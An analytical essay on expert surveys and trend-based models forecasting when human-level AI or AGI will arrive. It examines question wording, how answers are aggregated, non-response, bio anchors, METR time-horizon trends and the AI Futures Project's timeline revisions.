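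The event also depends on a panel's vote that AGI is commercially available. A company might build AGI but keep it for internal use, which would not count, or the panel might take years to agree about a system that did qualify. The 20% includes both possibilities, along with AGI that arrives in the twenty-second century. The chance that AGI never arrives should therefore be lower than 20%, though the survey doesn't show by how much.

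### What waiting teaches

The LEAP figures give a 20% chance to each of five outcomes: the panel's first agreement that AGI exists comes by 2039, between 2039 and 2050, between 2050 and 2065, between 2065 and 2100, or not before 2100. If 2039 passes without agreement, four outcomes remain, with a 25% chance each. If 2050 passes too, three remain, with a one-third chance each. If 2065 also passes, only two remain, and the chance of no agreement before 2100 has risen from 20% to 50% without anyone discovering a new obstacle.

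In general, after waiting until date *t* without an arrival, the chance that the event never happens is

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* × *G*(*t*)).

The numerator is the original chance that the event never happens. The denominator is the chance that it hasn't happened by date *t*, either because it never will or because it will happen later. For 2050, the LEAP figures give 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. "Never" here means "not before 2100". If half of the original 20% is the chance that AGI arrives after 2100, the chance that it never arrives at all starts at 10% and reaches 25% by 2065.

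The median year also moves as time passes:

| No agreement by | Chance of none before 2100 | New median year | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | About 2057 | About 31 |
| 2039 | 25% | 2065 | 26 |
| 2050 | 33% | About 2082 | About 32 |
| 2065 | 50% | 2100 | 35 |

A person who held this forecast could say for almost forty years that AGI was roughly thirty years away, without being inconsistent. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when one asks. A forecast that spreads its probability over many decades and leaves some for never will recede like this by itself, so a receding date doesn't prove that forecasters are guessing, though perhaps they are.

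How much a forecaster should learn from a period without HLMI depends on how likely they thought it was to arrive in that period. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that HLMI never arrives and, if it does arrive, a 10% chance that it arrives by 2027. If 2027 passes without HLMI, their probability that it never arrives rises only from 10% to 11%. HLMI's absence in the early years is weak evidence that it will never arrive, unless the forecaster had been confident that it would arrive early.

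The formula also assumes that the only new evidence is that AGI has not arrived. People in 2039 will know much more than that. If AI systems then outperform leading professionals on 85% of the tasks in every office job, the lack of a vote for AGI will be little reason to think it unreachable. If progress stopped in 2030 and nobody knows why, 25% will be too low.

### How surveys hide the doubt

Other surveys ask only for dates, which leaves less room for doubt about "whether". Müller and Bostrom asked their 170 respondents for the years by which HLMI, which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

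| Probability level | Respondents who ticked "never" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 7 | 4.1% |
| 90% | 28 | 16.5% |

The 28 people in the last row thought the chance of HLMI existing will never reach 90%, so their *p* was below 90%. That doesn't mean they thought HLMI will never exist, and most of them still gave a year for the 50% level. Only seven people thought HLMI will probably never exist, and only two gave it less than a 10% chance of ever existing.

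Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. Their widely quoted result that HLMI is 90% likely by 2075 therefore describes only the people who gave a year, at most 142 of the 170. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of those 142 answers, which is probably after 2075. The 50% result would hardly change, because only seven people answered "never" at that level.

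The number of "never" answers seems to understate respondents' doubt. Earlier in the questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim." That is about thirty people, yet only two ticked "never" at the 10% level. Either many of them misread the option, or they gave dates for something they had just said was unreachable.

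The most committed doubters may not have answered. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked AI research in 1965, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Only 31% of the people invited took part. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of those who hadn't replied and got three more responses, which provided no evidence that non-respondents expected HLMI later. Three responses are too few to rule this out, and anyone as hostile as Dreyfus would presumably have refused again.

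People can express far more doubt when asked directly. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "never", according to results that Müller and Bostrom later published. Some of the difference must come from the wording, since "every other aspect" of intelligence might include consciousness or emotion, which a machine doesn't need in order to do most jobs.

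In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take to reach each probability level. Some wrote "never" or "infinity" instead, and the researchers replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years. The effect is visible in the averages that *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports from the same data. For a 10% chance of FAOL, the average answer was about 508,000 years, though the median was 40. For a 90% chance, the average was about a million years and the median was 100. Roughly 390 people answered in this format, so two answers of 100 million years would produce the first average, and four would produce the second.

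About four such answers among some 860 people would explain the average for HLMI at the 90% level. That is around 0.5%, compared with the 16.5% who ticked the "never" box in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The two surveys polled different people a decade apart, and AI improved a great deal in between. But the later survey also set a much higher standard for HLMI, which should have produced more doubt. The most likely reason for much of the gap is that ticking a box is easier than typing "never" into a field meant for a number.

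The analysis then removes most of the remaining doubt. The gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers always rise to 100% eventually, so they allow no chance that HLMI never arrives. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 50, and say the chance will never reach 90%. A gamma curve through the first two points still reaches 90% after roughly 150 years and passes 99.9% within 500.

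Something similar happens to the answers of people who did give a year for 90%. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. The researchers chose the curve with the smallest total squared error in the probabilities. By that measure, turning a 90% chance into near-certainty is a minor error, because they differ by only ten percentage points. Adamczewski found a respondent who thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance that it wouldn't happen by then from one in ten to one in five thousand.

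These distortions have little effect on the published median. Adamczewski refitted the data with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely moved. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the worst errors were at the 10% and 90% points rather than in the middle. But a more flexible curve over years still can't represent the possibility that human-level machine intelligence never arrives.

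When a forecast can't assign any probability to "never", doubt about whether something will happen can show up as very late dates. In the original analysis, the combined forecast for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Nobody has any basis for choosing between 2843 and 2743, and the date is better understood as a sign that a sizeable minority of answers put full automation extremely far off or doubted that it would happen. Answers to the other format of the question are just as ambiguous. The median chance given for FAOL within 50 years was 10%, an answer that could come from someone who expects it in 2150 or from someone who thinks it will probably never happen, but the gamma curve treats both as predicting a late arrival.

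### If science continues

The HLMI dates in both surveys also depend on the assumption that no major disruption interrupts science. Without that assumption, the chance of HLMI by a given year is a weighted average of the chances with and without a disruption. For example, if there is a 10% chance of a major disruption before 2047, and a disruption would lower the chance of HLMI by that year from the survey's 50% to 20%, the overall chance is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20%, or 47%.

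The FAOL questions lack this assumption. Grace and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why FAOL forecasts are so much later, but it can't be the main one. The combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 but FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051. If the two are the same event, respondents would have to believe there is at least a 60% chance of a disruption severe enough to keep it from happening by mid-century.

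Readers can also correct for the same doubt twice. LEAP's 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so its probability has to be multiplied by 80%. The 2047 median for HLMI doesn't assume that HLMI ever arrives. Respondents gave the chance of HLMI by various dates, and their answers should already include any doubt about whether it is achievable. The only assumption left to correct for is the one about disruption. Multiplying the 50% by a further 80% or 90% for the risk that HLMI is impossible would count that doubt again.

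### What is left of the forecast

It is worth asking when human-level machine intelligence might arrive even if nobody knows whether it ever will. Someone who gave AGI only a 40% chance of arriving this century, but accepted the LEAP experts' conditional dates, would still have to give it a 10% chance by 2039 and a 20% chance by 2050. That forecast would have no median year, but these probabilities are much larger than the risks people insure their houses against.

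Uncertainty about *p*, the probability that human-level AI is ever built, doesn't help the skeptic either. Someone who thinks 60% and 100% are equally likely to be the right value, and who would expect the same dates in both cases if it is built, should use 80%. The dates would be irrelevant only if *p* were close to zero, and none of the arguments that human-level AI is impossible is strong enough to justify that.

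Doubt about whether AGI will arrive lowers the forecast probability of its arrival by any given date and flattens the curve, but the size of this effect can be calculated. A bigger problem for the LEAP forecast is that the experts may have had little basis for their conditional dates. If they had no good reason to say 2050 rather than 2035 or 2090, multiplying by 80% wouldn't fix that, and neither would being certain that AGI will arrive.

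## What do surveys of experts say, and how firm are the answers?

Experts with good reasons for a date should give roughly the same date no matter how a survey words the question. AI Impacts has been testing this since 2016. In October 2023 it invited around 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part (a response rate of 15%). Grace and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025. The table shows the date by which each survey's combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every task, and of FAOL, which covers every occupation.

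| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, it moved by 13 years and the FAOL date moved by 48. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between those last two surveys, which could reasonably have changed researchers' minds. The sample also grew from two venues to six, but people from the new venues held similar opinions.

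Oddly, though, researchers hardly changed their minds about particular tasks. The expected dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, moved earlier by only one year on average, and eleven moved later. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general impression of AI much more than their views on what it could soon do.

The 2023 forecasts aren't very consistent with each other either. Respondents gave AI even odds of being able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. But they expected even odds of machines outperforming people at every task, presumably including mathematics, three years sooner.

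AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers' dates moved earlier again. The 2047 and 2116 dates therefore no longer reflect what researchers believe. But the median estimate for solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems moved a few years later than in 2023, to about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

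### Years or probabilities

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents to one of two question formats. Some gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL) would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while the rest gave the probability that either one would arrive within certain numbers of years. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any curve fitting.

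| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Respondents asked for a year typically gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 20 years, by 2043, while those asked for a probability typically put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40, by 2063. AI Impacts assigned the two formats at random, so the groups should have held much the same opinions, and almost all of the 20-year difference must come from how the question was asked.

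The same thing happens with a narrower event, the automation of retail sales. About 85% of the people who gave years thought it had at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2043. But when others gave a probability for 2043, their median answer was 50%.

Nobody has established why the format matters, but AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. People who see "10 years" and "40 years" in a question may take them as a hint about the sensible range. Or they may be reluctant to assign a high probability to something so strange, and less reluctant when the question already gives the high probability and they only have to name a year.

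Grace and colleagues don't know which question format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. Curves fitted to the answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 (17 years away) among people who gave years, and by 2057 (34 years away) among people who gave probabilities. The published year, 2047, is a compromise between these and would have been noticeably different with only one format. The shift toward earlier dates is more robust, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined forecast from 2022.

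### Tasks or occupations

Changing "tasks" to "occupations" makes a bigger difference. When people gave years, the median answer was 20 years for even odds of HLMI but 40 years for only a 10% chance of FAOL. This can't be a fluke of one survey, because the gap between the two even-odds dates was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. It is the plainest contradiction in the 2023 results, which the blogger thezvi described in *AI Impacts Survey* as "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

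Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Respondents may have assumed that occupations include physical work but tasks don't. They may have overlooked the instruction to consider only feasibility, and pictured employers actually replacing their staff. Or they may have been influenced by the preceding questions. Before estimating when FAOL would arrive, they had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

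The occupations they named are some evidence against the first explanation. If they thought physical work was the main obstacle, they should have named plumbers and electricians often. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. AI researchers apparently expect jobs like their own to be among the hardest to automate.

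The influence of the preceding questions seems a better explanation. "Every task" is hard to picture, but it is easy to picture a surgeon and think of reasons why a machine would struggle to replace one. This doesn't tell us which date to believe, because someone who has just thought about surgeons has considered the matter more carefully but has also been steered toward the difficult cases.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a result for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI result, and one gave both.

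### What the average hides

A survey's overall forecast depends on how its hundreds of answers are combined. Suppose three respondents give FAOL a 1%, 5% and 90% chance of arriving by some date. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. Grace and colleagues used the mean. When Adamczewski used the median instead, the probabilities for early dates fell and those for late dates rose. This happened because most respondents give low probabilities for early dates and high ones for late dates, while a minority of optimists pulls the early means up and a minority of skeptics pulls the late means down.

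Opinions are most divided on FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. So the 50% chance of FAOL by 2116 is an average of people who think full automation will almost certainly have happened by then and people who think it almost certainly won't have, rather than a typical researcher's view. Opinions about HLMI also vary widely, but they don't split into two camps.

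The mean also depends little on how low the lowest forecasts are. The mean of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and lowering the 1% tenfold to 0.1% only reduces the mean to 5.05%. A well-known alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 3.2% and 1.0% for these two pairs. It only makes sense if extreme answers should be taken literally, and Adamczewski couldn't use it here because many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single zero would have made the combined forecast zero. He chose the median for convenience and rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

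Adamczewski also treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers with equal weight. His table compares the result with that of the original method. When he reran the original method, it gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2110, instead of the published 2116.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
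| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 rather than any single year. That is good advice, and the range fairly describes the middle of expert opinion, but it understates how uncertain the date is. The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the forecasts that went into it, which could not happen if all three used the same method. It happens because the median is unaffected by how far away the most skeptical respondents put the event.

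Adamczewski's figures for individual respondents show more clearly how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. Earlier graphs of the results had a narrow band around the average, which readers could mistake for agreement. The band shows only how precisely AI Impacts had measured the average opinion, so it gets narrower as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. A band wide enough for 95% of the individual forecasts would cover nearly the whole graph.

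Part of this spread exists because Adamczewski pooled answers to differently worded versions of the question. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

Researchers don't seem to know how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much".

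### Who is asked

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public through its LEAP panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project. In the spring of 2026, the panelists forecast when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute reports a median year of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, so technical experts don't always expect faster progress than generalists.

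People who work on the dangers of AI expect human-level AI much sooner than other experts do. In a survey of 59 attendees at a 2026 summit on existential safety, the median year was 2033. The median LEAP expert, assuming that AGI arrives this century, said 2050. The two groups may have had different events in mind, and the summit's attendees were not a random sample. People who expect human-level AI within a decade have an unusually strong reason to spend their careers on its risks. They may also have thought about timelines more than most AI researchers have. A survey can't separate these effects, because the same interest in AI's risks makes people both well informed and unrepresentative.

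The same problem arises with employees of AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the staff of Anthropic, where the study was done, with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff expected that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff also expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's employees see new models early and use them constantly. They also have a financial and reputational stake in rapid progress.

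Even leading researchers' views seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical that AI would set off explosive growth by improving itself. The sample is too small to establish the size of the difference, but its direction matches Anthropic's results.

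Forecasts also vary with where researchers studied. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. An undergraduate degree in Asia seems unlikely to teach someone when human-level AI will arrive, so the gap is probably due to a difference in general outlook.

### A question about other people's answers

Readers can also misunderstand what a panel was asked. In one LEAP question, panelists predicted how other panelists would answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the results as the panelists' own probabilities for the outcomes.

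The share of experts expected to say that something happened can be very different from the probability experts give to its happening. Suppose each member of a 100-person panel expects 30 members to eventually say AI progressed rapidly. The average prediction is 30%, which is a predicted share of votes. Reporting it as a 30% chance of rapid progress would be a mistake, because every member could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect 30 colleagues to judge it differently.

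A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum followed the problem in public. The institute revised its report and its forum post, and a blogger called titotal published a full explanation of the error. LEAP's AGI question also concerns the panel's opinion, but the answers to it are real probabilities of a majority vote.

### The people who didn't reply

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys more often complain about who took part. When Grace posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly doubted the value of any survey with a 15% response rate. The reader argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about the risks of AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did.

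Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. As precautions, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find instead of letting the survey spread among friends, paid participants, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

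Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end of the survey, and on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions answered none, but they could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction.

Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but there can't have been many of them, since only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought put the median chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, the same as respondents overall.

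These are good answers to the charge that worried researchers inflated the risk estimates, but they defend the dates less completely. A researcher who isn't worried about extinction may still be more likely to answer a survey about "the future of AI progress" if they think that future is close, and the comparison with people who had given the subject little thought concerns risk, not timing. High completion rates also don't rule out bias from people never opening the email. If the 15% who replied give HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, and the other 85% would have said 40%, the average for everyone invited would be 41.5%.

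The evidence Grace has on dates points to a small bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expect HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date, by less than two years on a rough calculation. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, and the difference Grace reports is that they expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

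Non-response is therefore a weakness, but probably not the most serious one. Even if all 20,000 researchers had replied, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" would presumably still have moved the forecast date by decades.

### What the answers are evidence of

In an AI Impacts survey from the autumn of 2023, the median chance that AI researchers gave to human-level AI by 2043 ranged from 2% to 50%, depending on which version of the question they were randomly assigned. Well-founded estimates would hardly have varied so much between versions. Most of the researchers probably had no fixed view and came up with a number when asked.

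Surveys are poor evidence of when human-level AI will arrive, but better evidence against claims that researchers agree about it. A quarter of respondents gave it more than a 60% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it less than 1%, so serious researchers neither all dismiss it as science fiction nor agree that it is close. Because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical since 2016, its surveys are also good evidence that opinion has moved toward earlier dates.

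Grace and colleagues are cautious about the dates because their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack skill at forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Similarly, a chemist who designs batteries knows the flaws of today's batteries well but may have no special insight into when electric planes will be cheaper than jets.

Researchers should be more reliable about their own specialties. In the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another twenty at the same speed. The median wait calculated this way was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL.

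This weakly supports the earlier date. HLMI requires human-level performance in every area, and the slowest areas could take far longer than the median one. But the calculation also assumes a constant rate of progress, and 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, compared with 17% who said it had been faster in the first half. The result depends heavily on whether that acceleration continues, which can't be determined from researchers' opinions alone.

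## What do forecasts built on trends and models rest on?

Some forecasters calculate a date for human-level machine intelligence instead of asking people for one. They usually take a quantity that has been growing steadily, estimate how much of it human-level AI would need, and work out when the trend will reach that amount. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is much harder to check whether the estimate is right or whether the trend will last.

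### Decades of failure

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a forecast about AGI that deliberately ignored almost everything known about AI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success, and roughly how often other ambitious research projects succeed. He called his answer a semi-informative prior.

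The simplest version treats each year as another attempt. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/*m*, then after *n* years of failure the chance in the next year is

1 / (*m* + *n*).

With *m* = 2, this is a rule of the mathematician Laplace, but it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year. Davidson preferred an *m* of about 300. After 64 years without success, that gives AGI a 1 in 364 chance of arriving in 2021 and about a 4% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. The chance by 2036 would be 9% with an *m* of 100 and 1.5% with an *m* of 1,000. Davidson also tried counting research effort or computing power instead of years, which gave higher figures because both were growing fast. Overall, he estimated a 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

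Those dates are still in the future, so nothing has refuted the estimate. But Davidson meant it as a starting point, to be adjusted for direct evidence of how close machines are to human-level intelligence. A great deal of such evidence now exists, and anyone who still gave 8% in late 2026 would be ignoring it.

### Biological anchors

A year before Davidson's report, his colleague Ajeya Cotra made a more ambitious forecast based on the computing power used to train AI. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the method and where it went wrong.

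Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how many operations it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra looked for comparable quantities in biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs, adjusted for whether the AI would have to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Another was all the computation that animals' brains performed during evolution. She took a weighted average of the anchors and estimated when developers could afford that much computation. This depended on their budgets, the price of chips, and algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result from less computation. Forecasters combine these factors into "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it.

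Cotra's central date fell in the 2050s. Her serious mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, though critics made fun of her anchors instead. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the research group Epoch later put the figure at 200%. With her smaller errors also corrected, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied. Her model required roughly a trillionfold increase, which takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

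Cotra based her estimate of 30% a year mainly on a single paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She lowered that figure because she expected slower progress on a task that researchers couldn't optimize for directly, but progress turned out to be faster. She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

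A date in the 2050s remains plausible, although Astral Codex Ten disagrees, because the LEAP experts' answers from the spring of 2026 imply an overall median of about 2057 for AGI. But one input to Cotra's model was clearly wrong, and correcting it moves the result by more than a decade. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into a related model that Davidson had published in 2023, the date moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra had already moved her own date to 2040 by 2022. Her model's range was also too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that it used single numbers for unknown growth rates, which made very early dates look too unlikely.

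### METR's trend

Cotra measured what developers put into AI. METR's time horizon measures what the resulting systems can do, which is closer to what a forecast is about. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the first step is to estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, and the second is to fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t* is

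1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* measures how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%, and this *h* is the model's time horizon.

METR estimated early on, using models going back to 2019, that the horizon doubled about every seven months. It has since grown faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because developers couldn't keep rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its results, once this training took up a large share of their computing budgets. By November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown, and Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

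The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without assuming that METR knows exactly how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace of growth, that would shift a forecast by only a little over four months.

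Long tasks are also scarce, which makes the newest models hard to measure. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

It is also unclear whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, so models moved through that range easily. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder than going from three minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but the best models had reached an hour by March 2025, so the easy range can't explain the growth since then.

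### From a trend to a date

The best-known forecast built on this trend comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a series of milestones, starting with the "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The original version worked roughly like this:

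1. Project the growth of effective compute.
2. Use METR's trend to estimate the time horizon at each level of effective compute.
3. Choose the horizon at which AI could fully automate coding, which gives the date of the automated coder.
4. Estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, and feed the faster progress back into the first step.

If the horizon keeps doubling, the first three steps reduce to one calculation. Going from 27 hours, METR's highest figure for November 2026, to a horizon of *H* hours takes log₂(*H*/27) doublings. That is 6.2 doublings for a working year of 2,000 hours and 7.8 for three working years.

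| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Three working years | March 2029 | June 2031 |

Tripling the target delays the automated coder by six to eleven months. Returning to the old, slower doubling time delays it by about two years. At the faster pace, the target would have to rise from one working year to 58 to cause an equally long delay.

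A forecaster also has to choose a success rate. The 27-hour horizon is for 50% success, but Kokotajlo's targets are for 80%, and the horizon at 80% is shorter. If it is a fifth as long, every date in the table becomes another 8 to 16 months later.

Nobody has measured how long a horizon needs to be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. A model might finish year-long tasks with clear instructions and still be unable to replace engineers who have to work out what the task is.

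The trend might also curve upward. Someone who can manage a five-year project can probably manage a six-year one, so longer tasks may eventually stop being much harder. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one working year in 17 months and three working years in 20. It becomes infinite after 36 months, because the doubling times (3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and so on) add up to 36. On this assumption AI passes every possible target by November 2029, so the choice of target hardly matters. A forecaster who assumes such a curve has settled much of the result before looking at any data. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree strongly about whether the trend curves this way and that the choice can lead to "vastly different predictions".

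### When AI speeds up AI research

The last step of the model is a feedback loop. AI that writes code faster lets researchers run more experiments, which produce better algorithms and so better AI. But experiments need chips, so doubling the output of a company's programmers doesn't double its progress. Researchers also need what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running.

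The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The one after that is "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Only TED-AI resembles human-level machine intelligence, and even it falls short of HLMI, which includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. A forecast of an automated coder in 2028 is therefore not a direct forecast of when a machine could replace a nurse or a plumber. The group expects the feedback loop to make the later milestones follow quickly. That may be right, but this part of the forecast has the least evidence, because no company has yet automated its research.

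Forecasts also depend on how much they assume AI will help with its own development before it can do all the coding. Kokotajlo and several colleagues had previously published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that AI progress was at first running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the scenario's model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

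### Three revisions in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates earlier, and they did so again in August.

| Median year for an automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the reasons for the April change were new data. METR had improved its set of tasks, newer models had kept up the fast trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision. Lowering the threshold may have been sensible, but it was a judgment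 that no measurement required.

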